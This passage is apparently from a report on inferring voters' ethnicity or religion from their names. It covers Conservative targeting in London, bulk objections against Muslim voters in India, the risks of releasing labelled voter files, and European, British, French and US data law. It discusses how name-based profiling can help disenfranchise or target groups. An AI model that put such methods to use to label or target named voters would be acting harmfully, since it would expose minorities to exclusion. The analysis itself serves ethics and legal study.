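The leaflets' content caused as much trouble as their targeting. According to MayorWatch, a London politics site, they told voters that Goldsmith had helped welcome India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, to Britain, and warned some of them that his Labour rival, Sadiq Khan, wanted to tax family jewellery. Khan is Muslim, and opponents accused Goldsmith of trying to exploit anti-Muslim feeling among Hindus and Sikhs, which he denied. A Conservative councillor, Binita Mehta, warned that the leaflets could look "stereotypical and patronising", but Goldsmith defended them.

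The campaign clearly sent letters aimed at particular ethnic groups, but it is less clear how it chose the recipients. The Forward's *London Mayor Candidate With Jewish Roots Accused of Racial Profiling* quotes a voter who assumed that the party had seen her surname on the electoral roll, which is plausible but a guess. Eastern Eye's *UK Information Commissioner says Conservative Party collected data on ethnicity* reports that the Conservatives bought onomastic data (ethnicity and religion guessed from names) on 10 million voters before the 2019 election, but that was a later campaign.

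People who received these letters found out that a party had filed them under an ethnic group, sometimes the wrong one, and was telling them what that group supposedly cared about. This harm was milder than losing a vote, which happened to nobody. A researcher who works for a campaign should expect the client to use the results this way, because that is what the client is paying for.

### Mass objections to voters in India

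Name-based targeting can also deprive people of their vote. India's Election Commission has been rebuilding the country's voter lists, state by state, in a special intensive revision. During the revision, a voter can file Form 7 to ask officials to remove someone else from the list, for example because that person has moved or registered twice.

*Inside the bulk objections targeting Muslims in Uttarakhand's SIR* (Singh and Kumar, 2026) traced 6,500 objections to voters' enrolment in the northern Indian state of Uttarakhand to five men, all linked to the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), India's governing party. Every voter they named was Muslim. One man, Rajesh Tiwari, filed 4,855 of the 4,857 objections in the constituency of Kichha, mostly claiming that the voter was already enrolled. A former BJP legislator said that Tiwari's review had found more than 8,000 voters who were also registered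 in the neighbouring state. But Muslims make up only about 28% of Kichha's voters, and it is hard to see how an honest search for duplicates would find only Muslims.

Some of the requests apparently worked. For *A BJP worker in Uttarakhand objected*, Singh and Kumar (2026) spoke to Kichha voters who said they had complied with every official notice and were still removed from the roll. Officials then asked some of them to enrol again as first-time voters.

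A similar pattern appeared in the southern state of Karnataka. Sheth and Raju report in *Same pattern, more names* that 20 people filed 523 of 525 late objections in the constituency of Bhalki, nearly all against Muslims. One objection claimed that Vakeel Ahmed Munshi, who has run a shop in the same spot for 37 years, no longer lived at his address. Deccan Chronicle's *BJP Leaders Booked For Using Form 7 To Cut Muslim Votes* (2026) reports that police in Karnataka have opened cases against BJP leaders over alleged attempts to delete Muslim voters.

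It is often unclear who organised the objections. In Jhabrera, another Uttarakhand constituency, nearly half the objections carried the names of 35 people, and all 35 told Singh and Kumar (*Uttarakhand SIR*, 2026) that someone had forged their signatures. In Hyderabad, police are investigating a BJP agent in connection with 30 allegedly false forms, and the party's state president denies that its agents filed any, according to The Pioneer's *Owaisi alleges Form 7 bid targeted 122 Muslim voters in Goshamahal* (2026).

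Officials have confirmed that many mass requests were baseless, but not that they targeted Muslims. According to Roy's *UP SIR*, the Election Commission's lawyer told the Supreme Court in October 2026 that officials in Uttar Pradesh had received false requests in bulk and had not acted on them. The petitioners' claim that some of these requests singled out one community remains an allegation. In Bhusawal, Maharashtra, officials checked 14,567 requests and found only 74 voters they could properly delete, according to Patrika (2026), a Hindi-language news outlet. Patrika does not give those voters' religion.

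Whoever picked the targets probably needed no software. Indian voter lists don't record religion, but they print each voter's name and usually that of a parent or spouse. Most people in India can tell a typical Muslim name from a typical Hindu one. The objectors did need permission to file in bulk. The Election Commission's 2023 manual limited a party's agent to 10 forms a day. The commission raised the limit to 50 for some state revisions in 2025, and in January 2026 it removed the limit for West Bengal, although more than five forms from one person would trigger a review. In October 2026 it capped each person at 10 forms for an entire revision.

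A cap like that probably protects voters better than anything a researcher can do. But the Indian cap was gone within about three years, so a researcher shouldn't rely on a cap when deciding whether a list is safe to release.

Journalists who expose this kind of targeting generally have to infer religion too, since the rolls don't record it. International IDEA (2026), an intergovernmental body that studies elections, reports that officials in West Bengal removed up to 9.1 million names, nearly 12% of the electorate, before the April 2026 state election. Article 14's *Expense & Queues To Non-Existence* puts the Muslim share of the deletions at 34%, against 27% of the state's population. If Muslims are also 27% of voters, officials deleted about 15% of Muslim voters and 11% of other voters.

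That gap doesn't prove that anyone selected voters by religion. Officials excluded about 2.7 million of those people over "logical discrepancies", such as six voters who named the same father, and such a rule can affect one community more than others even if nobody labels voters by religion. Hindus also lost their votes on a large scale. PARI, a rural news archive, reported mass deletions of Hindu names in 15 constituencies dominated by the Matua, a Hindu community. But Alt News, a fact-checking site, found that Muslims were the overwhelming majority of the voters whom officials had flagged for review in six constituencies. Nobody could have debated this without some way to infer religion. Alt News only had to count Muslim voters, though, while an objector needs the names of individual voters.

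### Whether one more study adds any risk

Researchers can reply that one more study changes nothing because the methods are already public. The census tables and Imai and Khanna's software are free, and anyone who can get a voter file can use them to label voters by race or ethnicity.

The reply is basically right about code. A script that runs BISG on a new state gives a hostile reader nothing they couldn't already download, and withholding it would stop other researchers from checking the work. The reply may or may not hold for other material a study releases.

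| What the researcher releases | What others can already get | What the release adds |
|---|---|---|
| Code for a standard method | Free software and census tables | Almost nothing |
| A name dictionary | Census tables of first and last names, and larger dictionaries from Southern voter files | Little for broad US groups, but a lot for a religion or caste that no public table covers |
| A trained model | Similar models for common US groups | Little if it is no more accurate than existing ones, and more if it covers a new group |
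| Turnout totals for large areas | Census counts of residents by race | New knowledge about groups, but nobody's name |
| Named people with addresses and inferred ethnicity | A voter file, which the user would still have to label | A finished list of targets |

The Gujarat branch leader's story of listing a city's Muslim shops in a morning is probably the best evidence for the claim that attackers don't need a researcher. But he had good reason to play down the preparation, and listing shops in one's own city is easier than labelling millions of strangers. The Delhi case is evidence against the claim, because the attackers there apparently needed several sources to be sure of finding everyone.

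Texas is a better test, because the labels were easy to get there and their buyers left records. The Census Bureau's surname data were public, so the commission could have flagged Hispanic names itself, but its researcher ticked a box to get the flag instead. Kobach, the vice chairman, couldn't say what the flag was for, and it is doubtful that anyone would have built it from scratch without a clear purpose. People may take ready-made labels that they would never have made themselves.

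This is why the reply fails for a list of named people. Making such a list takes a voter file, some programming, and a few days of matching addresses to census blocks. That is easy for a determined and skilled person but enough work to deter many others. Privacy International's *Voter Disenfranchisement* argues that recording irrelevant information such as religion in a voter register violates privacy and makes disenfranchisement easier. A researcher who publishes inferred ethnicity next to voters' names does the same thing without any official having decided on it. The reply's logic is also flawed, because if each of fifty researchers releases a list on the ground that one more makes no difference, the fifty lists together can make a large difference.

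How much a list adds to the risk of misuse also depends on the group and the place. Texas already sells a Hispanic surname flag, so another list of Hispanic surnames there adds very little. Georgia's voter file records race, so predicted labels would mostly duplicate, less accurately, data that is already on sale. Muslim names in India are easy to recognize without software, which would mainly save time for someone filing objections to voter registrations.

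The risk of misuse is hardest to weigh for Black voters in states that don't record voters' race. Black and White Americans share so many surnames that nobody can identify Black voters from a list of names alone, so a prediction that combines names with addresses gives a misuser new information. But those are also the states where researchers have the best reason to predict race.

Some potential misusers have better data than any researcher can offer. In Texas, the disputed voter removals come from checks against SAVE, a federal database of immigration and citizenship status, rather than from surnames. The Texas Tribune (2026) described a lawsuit by Latino and voting rights groups seeking to stop officials from removing voters solely because SAVE flagged them. A state that can check its voters against SAVE has little use for a surname model, so private groups, campaigns and individuals are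 more likely to misuse one.

### Assessing a turnout study

Suppose a researcher wants to measure Black and White turnout in Ohio, one of the states that don't ask voters their race, and has decided that no method less intrusive than inferring voters' race will work. Those most likely to misuse the results are people who want to send Black voters false information about when or where to vote, groups that challenge registrations in bulk, and campaigns that want to know whom to leave out of their turnout drives.

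All of them can already use a free census map to pick the neighbourhoods where most residents are Black, but they would miss every Black voter who lives somewhere else. In the earlier worked example of BISG, a voter with a mostly Black surname had a 53% chance of being Black in an area where four in five residents were White. Someone using a census map would not find that voter, but someone using a labelled file would. The file would also show whether the person usually votes, because the voting history is in the same row.

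The file of voters labelled by inferred race is the most dangerous output, and the study doesn't need to publish it. The program can calculate each voter's probabilities, add them to the county totals and discard them without saving a list. The researcher can then publish the code and the totals. The totals don't show which voters to target, but they can still do harm. They show where Black turnout is high, which could help someone trying to suppress it, and even a count of surnames can stir up hostility, as one of house buyers did in New Zealand.

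Other researchers can usually check the work without the labelled data. They can get the voter file from the state or a vendor, accept any terms that come with it, and run the published code themselves. This takes some time and money, and their numbers will differ slightly if the state has updated its file since. These drawbacks do some harm to science, but much less than the harm of posting the likely race and home address of every voter in Ohio.

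An assessment like this can only cover the misusers the researcher thinks of. The people who kept Delhi's gurdwara records had no reason to foresee who would misuse them, and a government or employer that is harmless today may not be in ten years. If a project needs to keep individual labels, for example to follow the same voters over several elections, the researcher should assume that someone hostile will eventually get the file, and should ask whether the study would still be worth doing.

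## European and British law on inferred ethnicity

In the United States, a researcher who judges a study worth the risk can usually get a voter file and start work. In the European Union or the United Kingdom, the researcher needs a legal exception before using software to infer anyone's ethnicity from their name. The main EU law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Britain kept its own version, the UK GDPR, after leaving the EU, and the Data Protection Act 2018 supplements it. These laws apply to political parties, universities and data vendors.

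### Article 9 and its exceptions

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing personal data "revealing racial or ethnic origin", political opinions, religious beliefs and several other characteristics. Lawyers call these special category data. Processing means almost anything done with data, including calculating and storing them.

Ten exceptions follow the prohibition, and five of them could matter for voters' names:

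- explicit consent
- a political body's dealings with its own members and regular contacts
- data that the person has clearly made public
- a substantial public interest set out in EU or national law
- research and statistics

Anyone who relies on an exception to Article 9 also needs one of the six legal grounds in Article 6, such as a public task or a legitimate interest. An organisation that breaks Article 9 can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

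The GDPR restricts the processing of personal data "revealing" racial or ethnic origin. A vendor could argue that inferred ethnicity falls outside this rule, but the Court of Justice of the European Union, which has the final word on what the GDPR means, has rejected each part of that argument in three cases that did not concern ethnicity. The argument would be that an electoral register has no ethnicity column and BISG adds only probabilities, so a 53% chance of belonging to a group reveals nothing about anyone, and a wrong guess reveals even less.

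### Three EU rulings on deduced data

The first case, OT (C-184/20), came from Lithuania. The head of an environmental organisation that received public money had failed to file a declaration of private interests, which the state's ethics commission would have published online. The declaration included the name of the person's spouse or partner, from which a reader could usually infer the person's sexual orientation. In August 2022 the Court held that Article 9 covers data that reveal a sensitive characteristic indirectly, through comparison or deduction. Looking up a surname in a census table to find its ethnic make-up is the same kind of deduction.

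Meta Platforms (C-252/21), decided in July 2023, began when Germany's competition authority restricted how Facebook could combine its users' accounts with records of the other websites and apps they visited. Some of those visits, such as to a gay dating service, can reveal sensitive information about a person. The Court held that Article 9 applies even if the information is incorrect or the company was not trying to obtain it. It added that visiting a site does not count as making a sensitive fact public. By the same reasoning, voters have not made their ethnicity public when the law requires their names to appear on a register.

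In Lindenapotheke (C-21/23), a German pharmacist sold non-prescription medicines through Amazon, and a competitor sued him for handling customers' health data without their explicit consent. The Court ruled in October 2024 that the orders counted as health data, even though the customer was only probably the person who would take the medicine. It rejected an argument by one of its advisers that such orders reveal too little about anyone's health because people also buy medicines for relatives. Of the three rulings, this is the closest to BISG, because BISG produces only probabilities.

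Together the rulings make it hard to argue that a calculated ethnicity falls outside Article 9. They may go too far, though, because anyone can guess something about the ethnicity of a person named Patel. Read literally, they would make every payroll and school register special category data, and employers do not treat payrolls that way. An EU researcher who runs a name classifier should assume that Article 9 applies, but it is less clear whether it applies to someone who only holds a list of names.

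In a related dispute about voters, Austria's postal company had used social and demographic data to estimate which party people were likely to favour, and sold the results for targeted advertising. One man, offended by the party it had linked him to, claimed €1,000 in compensation. The Austrian courts treated the estimate as special category data and ordered the company to stop processing it. The Court of Justice ruled in May 2023 that a breach of the GDPR does not by itself entitle someone to compensation. The claimant has to show actual damage, although it doesn't have to be serious. A voter wrongly labelled as Hindu or Muslim in a party's database would also have to show damage, and most would find that hard with a label they had never seen.

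### The British test

The UK's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives more practical guidance in *What is special category data?*, as updated in April 2024. The ICO accepts that many surnames are associated with an ethnicity or religion, but says an organisation needs no special exception just to keep names in a customer database. Article 9 applies if the organisation intends to infer someone's ethnicity or to treat them differently because of such an inference, however confident it is in the inference.

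Under the earlier guidance, the certainty of an inference mattered. The ICO said the update explained an unchanged policy more clearly. But a party reading the older wording might reasonably have thought that a rough guess was safer than a good one, which would have encouraged bad methods.

The British test and the EU rulings give the same result for anyone who runs BISG or a name classifier on a register, because that person clearly intends to infer ethnicity. They differ in two other situations. A council that holds a register and infers nothing is safe under the British test, but the EU Court's reasoning leaves some doubt. The second situation is a campaign that uses a proxy but denies any interest in ethnicity. It might send one leaflet to people with 200 selected surnames and say that it chose the names for their past response rates. The British test depends on what the campaign intended,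 which is hard to prove, whereas the EU Court would look at what the data reveal. British courts may take the three EU rulings into account but are not bound by them.

The April 2024 wording was still in place in June 2025, when the Data (Use and Access) Act became law and the regulator put its data protection guidance under review. The Act lets ministers add categories of special category data but does not remove ethnicity, so the test will probably remain. Anyone relying on the exact wording should check the current version.

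### The Conservative Party's ethnicity data

Between June and September 2019, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) audited seven parties: the Conservatives, Labour, the Liberal Democrats, the Scottish National Party, the Democratic Unionist Party, Plaid Cymru and the UK Independence Party. The ICO's *Audits of data protection compliance by UK political parties* (2020) describes how each party built its database from the full electoral register, with more than 45 million records, and added other information, such as canvassing answers and census data. The three largest parties also bought estimates about individual voters from commercial suppliers.

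The Conservatives had bought data on country of origin, ethnicity and religion inferred from people's names, and had attached them to the records of 10 million voters, more than a fifth of the register. The party's London campaign had already made mistakes with this kind of sorting in 2016, when it sent letters that misjudged their recipients' backgrounds.

Labour had once bought similar data, but stopped because it could not justify using them after the GDPR and the Data Protection Act 2018 took effect. By the time of the audits, the only name-based estimates it bought were of gender. Since Labour concluded without prompting that it had no legal basis for using such data, it is hard to excuse the Conservatives on the ground that the law was new or obscure.

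In Britain, the Data Protection Act lets a registered party process data about people's political opinions when this is necessary for its political activities, so a party may record that someone leans Labour. This exception doesn't include ethnicity or religion. Explicit consent would have required asking 10 million people, and the exception for a political body's own members and regular contacts doesn't cover the whole electorate.

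The ICO told the parties that they must stop processing data such as estimated ethnicity if they could not identify an exception that covered it, but this was an audit recommendation and carried no penalty. The ICO relied on voluntary compliance because the parties had cooperated, and kept the option of formal action if they failed to improve. It had paused the work for the December 2019 general election and published its findings eleven months later, so voters learned about the labels only after the election.

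The clearest statement about the law came in January 2021, when the commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, appeared before a House of Commons committee. A minister, John Whittingdale, had told the Commons that the party had not broken the law, according to Computer Weekly's *Conservatives broke data law to racially profile millions*. When John Nicolson, a Scottish National Party MP, pressed her, Denham said, "It was illegal to collect the ethnicity data." She added that the party had deleted the data on her office's recommendation, and that she would otherwise have ordered it to.

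Campaigners thought the response far too weak. Jim Killock of the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group told Computer Weekly that the regulator still had not explained what parties could and could not do. Aaron Drapkin of the privacy website ProPrivacy warned of a terrible precedent if the party faced no consequences. The regulator's approach had some merit, since these were its first full audits of parties and they did get the data deleted. But the party kept whatever advantage the labels had given it. In June 2021 the same regulator fined the Conservatives £10,000 under a different law for sending 51 unwanted marketing emails. A party comparing the two cases could conclude that it would be punished more heavily for unlawful emails than for unlawful ethnic profiling.

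Voters also struggle to find out what a party has inferred about them. The Open Rights Group's *Complaint submitted under Article 77 of the General Data Protection Regulation* describes how four people connected to the group asked the main parties in 2019 for the records held on them. Matthew Rice asked Labour in May and received an incomplete reply in November, although the law normally allows one month. The reply was 108 pages of tables with unexplained scores. Another of the four, Charles Pascal Crowe, found that Labour had recorded him as married with an estimated income of £125,000.

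The complaint was mainly about the meaning of "necessary". Labour argued that its profiling was necessary because it helped the party communicate with voters and win enough seats to govern. The Open Rights Group replied that this reading would make anything that helps win an election necessary, leaving the word with no effect. The group's argument is better. If usefulness were enough, a party with an exception for political opinions could justify using almost any data that improved its predictions of how people vote, and data on ethnicity often improves them.

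### What a university researcher can rely on

Universities can use a research exception that is generally unavailable to political parties. Article 9 of the GDPR allows processing of special category data for scientific research or statistics, but only under EU or national law that includes suitable safeguards, so the details vary by country. German law lets researchers process this data without consent if their interest substantially outweighs that of the people concerned, and requires them to anonymise it as soon as the research allows.

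The British research exemption requires the research to be in the public interest. It excludes research that is likely to cause someone substantial damage or distress and, except for approved medical research, research that serves decisions about a particular person. A party that wants to know a voter's ethnicity to choose which leaflet to send or whose door to knock on is making decisions about particular people, whereas a turnout study needs only totals.

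| Exception | Party labelling voters for a campaign | University studying turnout |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit consent | Only by asking each voter | Practical for a survey, but not for a whole register |
| A political body's members and regular contacts | Only for those people | Not available |
| Data the person has clearly made public | Doesn't fit, because voters published no ethnicity | Doesn't fit, for the same reason |
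| UK exception for registered parties | Covers political opinions only | Not available |
| UK exception for monitoring equality between groups | Not for campaigning | Arguable for a study of unequal turnout |
| Research and statistics | No, because the label decides how the party treats people | Yes, with safeguards |

The research exception no longer covers inferred ethnicity labels once they go back to a party's campaign, even if the party hired a university to produce them.

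The main safeguards are in Article 89 of the GDPR, which Britain has since moved to a separate chapter of its own version. Researchers must use no more data than they need, and must use data that do not identify anyone if those data can answer their question. This necessity test is a legal duty, whereas American researchers apply it only if they feel obliged to or their university requires it. A European researcher who labels a million named people by ethnicity when a survey would have answered the question has a legal problem as well as an ethical one.

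### Classifying an English electoral register

Suppose a researcher at an English university wants to compare the turnout of South Asian and White British voters in a city's council election. The city has 200,000 registered voters, and the researcher plans to predict their ethnicity from their names.

Getting the electoral register is the hardest step. In England and Wales, election regulations give parties, candidates and elected politicians a right to the full register. Credit reference agencies can buy it, and the police and some public bodies can also obtain it, but the regulations don't include universities. Anyone can buy the open register, but it omits everyone who has opted out, a large share of voters who are probably not a random sample. Members of the public may also inspect the full register under supervision and take handwritten notes, but copying 200,000 names this way is impractical.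 The British Library holds past registers, which researchers can use more freely after ten years. Using the full register for a purpose that the regulations don't allow is a criminal offence.

The researcher also needs to know who voted. The marked register, the copy on which polling staff tick off each voter, contains this information and is subject to similar restrictions.

The most promising route is probably to ask the council to do the counting. The regulations appear to let a council use its own copy of the full register for statistics as long as it releases no names or addresses. The university could write the code, and the council could run it and release only the totals. However, the council would then be responsible for the processing, and it might well not want to be known for sorting its voters by ethnicity.

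If the council agrees, it and the university have to settle the legal grounds before anyone runs the code. Both can usually cite a public task as the ordinary ground. They can cite research under Article 9, provided that predicting ethnicity is necessary. Britain has good alternatives to prediction. The census records ethnicity, and the British Election Study, an academic survey, asks people their ethnicity and checks the marked register to see whether they voted. A companion survey in 2010 interviewed about 2,800 people from ethnic minorities. Because of such surveys, a claim that names are necessary for a national figure would fail. The claim is stronger for one city's council election, because the surveys provide almost no information about it.

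The next step is a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks and how to reduce them. The GDPR requires one for large-scale processing of special category data, and processing data on 200,000 voters is surely large-scale. The assessment should record who could misuse the labels, whom the method misclassifies most often, and when the council will delete the individual predictions. If it finds a high risk that cannot be reduced, the council must consult the regulator before starting.

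The council and the university must also consider what to tell voters. An organisation that gets personal data from somewhere other than the person concerned normally has to inform that person within a month. Writing to 200,000 people would cost about £200,000 if each letter cost a pound to print and post. The GDPR makes an exception where informing people would take disproportionate effort, and it mentions research in particular. The ICO told parties that wanted to use this exception to carry out an impact assessment and document how they had weighed the effort against the effect on voters. A university would be wise to do the same. It would also have to publicise the study, for instance on the council's website and in local newspapers, partly so that people can argue about it.

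During the calculation, the council should keep each prediction as a probability. Anyone handling personal data has a duty to keep it accurate, and the ICO points out that this duty covers inferences used in dealing with people. An entry of "South Asian: 0.62" accurately records an estimate, but shortening such entries to "South Asian" would make them wrong for many people.

If the researcher then wants to invite voters to a follow-up survey, choosing those whose names look South Asian is riskier than counting them. Selecting people to contact by their inferred ethnicity is arguably a decision about them as individuals, which the research exception does not allow. It is safer to choose neighbourhoods where the census shows many South Asian residents and invite people there at random.

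A voter who reads the notice can object to being included. The university may refuse if the research is necessary for a task in the public interest, but dropping a few dozen people from 200,000 would not change the results, so it has little reason to refuse. Once the council has deleted the predictions, the totals no longer identify anybody, and the GDPR does not restrict their publication.

British law thus gives universities an exception that lets them label voters by ethnicity, but no right to the full register, which a turnout study also needs. Parties have that right, but no exception that lets them label the register by ethnicity for a campaign.

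### French limits on ethnic statistics

France goes further than the GDPR. Its constitution guarantees equality before the law without distinction of origin, race or religion, and the French census doesn't ask about race or ethnicity. In 2007 parliament passed a provision to make studies of diversity and discrimination easier. The Constitutional Council struck it down that November, holding that such studies may use objective data but may not be based on ethnic origin or race.

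Names fall awkwardly between the two. The Council's official commentary listed names as an example of objective data, along with geographical origin and previous nationality. In the same year, France's data protection authority, the CNIL, recommended letting researchers analyse first names and surnames to detect discrimination, under certain conditions, but opposed a national set of ethnic and racial categories. So a French researcher may be able to study whether people with North African first names vote less often, but would have a much weaker legal case for calling them an ethnic group. The distinction has some basis, because the researcher has observed only the names.

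Under the French penal code, recording a person's racial or ethnic origin in a file without consent, except where the law allows it, is punishable by up to five years in prison and a €300,000 fine. In 2015 Robert Ménard, the mayor of Béziers in southern France, said on television that 64.6% of pupils in the city's schools were Muslim, and that he knew this from their first names. Prosecutors opened an investigation and police searched the town hall, but the prosecutors closed the case after finding no file, since the names had been counted by eye and only the percentage kept.

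Turnout researchers have less need to infer origin from names in France than in Britain. Any French voter can get a copy of the electoral roll, which gives each person's place of birth, by promising not to use it commercially. Voters can also consult the signed polling lists for ten days after an election. Researchers can therefore compare the turnout of people born in France and people born abroad. But these records do not show the turnout of immigrants' children and grandchildren, which is often the question of most interest.

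### Political advertising rules and the AI Act

Since October 2025, a separate EU law on political advertising, Regulation 2024/900, has restricted the use of personal data to target online political advertisements. The advertiser must have collected the data from the people concerned, with their explicit and separate consent to political advertising. Even then, the advertiser may not use profiling based on special category data. Explicit consent can therefore make ethnic profiling lawful under the GDPR, but not for online political advertising under the new law. The regulation exempts messages to a party's own members and subscribers.

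The targeting rules cover only online advertising. Printed letters like those sent in London in 2016 would fall outside them, although the GDPR would still apply to the mailing list. The rules also do not apply in Britain, which left the EU before they were passed. Google and Meta stopped carrying political advertising in the EU around the time the law took effect, so its ban on ethnic profiling has applied to fewer advertisements than its drafters expected.

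The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, bans the use of AI systems that sort individuals by their biometric data to infer their race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation. The ban has applied since February 2025. Biometric data come from measuring the body or behaviour, as in face recognition, so names do not count. This ban therefore covers software that guesses a voter's ethnicity from a photograph but not software that guesses it from the voter's name. The difference has little to do with how much either method reveals, since names may well give the more accurate answer.

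The AI Act's rules on "high-risk" systems might also cover a campaign's name classifier. The Act imposes extra duties on these systems, which include those intended to influence how people vote, but it excludes tools whose output voters never see directly, such as software for organising a campaign. A party could argue that its classifier only sorts a mailing list, and its opponents could answer that voters do see the result, because the classifier chose the letter they receive. It is uncertain which argument would succeed, and the question will not matter until the duties apply. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028.

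The EU AI Act exempts AI systems built solely for scientific research. It probably does not cover BISG, which multiplies figures from published tables and does not learn on its own. A neural network trained on names, or a large language model asked to classify them, would count as AI. The GDPR still applies in all of these cases, whether or not the method counts as AI.

### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission considered removing inferred ethnicity from Article 9's automatic protection. In November 2025 it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. A draft leaked beforehand would have limited Article 9 to data that directly reveal a characteristic such as ethnic origin. According to *EU Digital Omnibus Package*, an analysis by the law firm Gibson Dunn, characteristics deduced through profiling or cross-referencing would no longer have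 been covered automatically.

Brandstätter (2025) reported in *Simplifying of EU privacy rules leaves sensitive data definition untouched* that the Commission dropped the change to the GDPR's definition of sensitive data before publishing its proposal. Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws* describes the change as the most controversial part of the leaked version. In *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*, Newman (2025) quoted Anu Talus, who chairs the European Data Protection Board, as saying she was "quite relieved".

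The rest of the package is still under negotiation. The member states' governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They kept the existing definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to narrow (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Rudl (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, and that the European Parliament should settle its own in February. The Council and Parliament can start negotiating a final text only after that.

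A proposed exception would allow some special category data in the development of AI systems. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft from June, limits it to sensitive data that get into a system incidentally, despite the developer's steps to keep them out. It would not apply where the developer's purpose requires the sensitive data. A team that trains a model to predict ethnicity from names needs ethnicity labels, so it would still have to rely on the research exception or another existing one.

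Researchers might gain a little from the other changes. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a note from the same month, lists a common definition of scientific research, a single EU list of the kinds of processing that require an impact assessment, and an exemption from some duties to inform people when an organisation reuses data for research. In an earlier draft, the Council's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), that exemption covers data the organisation itself collected from the people concerned. Researchers who use an electoral register get the data from a public authority, and the GDPR already excuses them from writing to everyone when the effort would be disproportionate.

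The definition of research could matter more, because it would decide who can use the research exception. The Council of the EU would let private companies count as researchers, but would require the work to be independent and to add to society's general knowledge. Anyone claiming to do research would have to show this from the objective features of the project. A consultancy that labelled voters for a party and called the work a study of turnout would probably fail, because a private canvassing list adds only to the party's knowledge.

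## United States law on voter files and inferred race

No one in the United States needs a legal exception to infer a voter's race. American law mostly governs who can get the voter file and how people use the inferences, such as in drawing districts or bringing a lawsuit. A researcher in Ohio can therefore do work that would require months of paperwork at an English university, but has much less legal protection than a researcher in England if someone else wants the results.

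### Who can get a voter file

The main federal rule on access is in the National Voter Registration Act of 1993, which requires states to let the public inspect records of what they do to keep voter lists accurate and current. This lets outsiders check whether officials are removing the right people. The Act exempts six states, and it does not specify whether the voter list itself counts as one of those records.

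Courts disagree about whether federal law requires states to disclose their voter files. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that the disclosure requirement covers Maine's file, and it struck down the state's limits on how people could use the file and its ban on publishing voters' names. According to a commentary on Casemine, a legal research site, the Voter Reference Foundation took New Mexico's voter data off its website after officials threatened to prosecute. The court in that case also held that federal law overrode the state's limits on use and online publication.

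The appeals court for the western states took the opposite view in April 2026. In *Public Interest Legal Foundation v. Nago*, the court upheld the dismissal of a suit for Hawaii's statewide registration data, in an opinion by Friedland (2026). According to Legal Newsline, nine western states can now keep their lists closed, though one of them, Idaho, was never subject to the Act. The Honest Elections Project (2026), a conservative advocacy group, has urged the Supreme Court to settle the question.

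State law decides most of the rest, and it varies enormously.

- **North Carolina** posts its whole file online. Anyone can download it free, without giving a reason, and it includes the race and ethnicity that voters reported.
- **California** requires an application and releases the file only for election, scholarly, journalistic, political or government purposes. State law also forbids sending the data abroad or letting anyone outside the country see them online. The penalty for unauthorised use is 50 cents for each record each time, which for all of the state's roughly 23 million voters would come to more than $11 million.
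- **Hawaii** keeps everything except a voter's name and district or precinct confidential, unless the use is for "election or government purposes", according to Democracy Docket, a news site that follows voting lawsuits.

These rules affect the method as well as the paperwork. A California researcher who sends voters' names to a language model on a foreign server, or shares the file with a co-author in London, probably breaks state law. In Hawaii, a researcher with only the public fields can't locate a voter's census block, so BISG would have to use the racial make-up of the whole precinct. Hawaii also has many Filipino residents, whose Spanish surnames are a known source of error for BISG.

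Most researchers use a vendor's file instead, which adds a contract on top of state law. Terms differ, but a university licence typically limits the file to non-commercial research by the university's staff and students, and forbids them to pass on records or publish anything that identifies a voter. A vendor can't grant rights that the state withheld, so clients usually have to promise to obey each state's limits too.

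Licences rarely forbid inferring race, and vendors sell such inferences themselves. However, some contracts treat anything derived from the file as the vendor's data, so researchers should check who controls the column of inferred race. Under such a contract, a ban on sharing records would also stop a researcher from depositing the labelled file in a public archive. This is one of the few American rules that protect voters from this kind of release, though its purpose is to protect the vendor's product.

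### Privacy law and predicted race

No general federal privacy statute covers inferring a voter's race. The Privacy Act of 1974 limits what federal agencies do with personal records, but it doesn't bind universities, campaigns or vendors. Federal law does prohibit some harmful uses. Before the 2020 election, two political operatives, Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman, paid for automated calls targeting Black neighbourhoods. The calls falsely claimed that voting by mail would expose people to the police and debt collectors. In 2023 a federal judge found that the two men had broken the Voting Rights Act's ban on intimidating voters, among other laws. Compiling and keeping a list of Black voters would not by itself have broken those laws.

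About twenty states now have general privacy laws, and these usually list racial or ethnic origin as sensitive data. Whether they cover a researcher's BISG estimates depends on whether an inference counts as sensitive data and whether the law applies to the researcher.

| State | Does inferred ethnicity count? | Are non-profits covered? | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Yes, the statute names inferences | No | A business must limit its use of the data if the person asks |
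| Colorado | Yes, under state regulations | Yes | Consent, with narrow exceptions |
| Maryland | Unsettled; the law covers data "revealing" origin | Yes, with narrow exceptions | No processing unless strictly necessary for a service the person requested, and no sale |
| Virginia | Unsettled, same wording | No, and political organisations are also exempt | Consent |

All four laws exclude publicly available information, including information from government records. A vendor could argue that this exclusion covers its race inferences because they are based on names and addresses from a public voter file. The argument is weak in California because the inferences themselves are not in the public record. In 2022 the state's attorney general advised that a business must tell consumers what it has inferred about them, even if it worked from public records.

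California's right to limit the use of sensitive data applies only when a business collects or processes the data to infer characteristics about someone. A vendor running BISG clearly meets this condition, which resembles the British regulator's test. However, the law covers only for-profit businesses above certain sizes. A voter in Los Angeles can ask a large data vendor to limit its use of a predicted ethnicity, but has no such right against a university, a charity or a candidate's campaign.

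Maryland's law, which has applied to data processing since April 2026, is much stricter. It does not let organisations rely on consent to process sensitive data. They must need the data to provide something the person asked for, and voters have not asked for their race to be inferred. Read literally, the law would stop a private university or a voting rights charity from running BISG on Maryland's voters if it handles enough people's data to be covered. State bodies are exempt.

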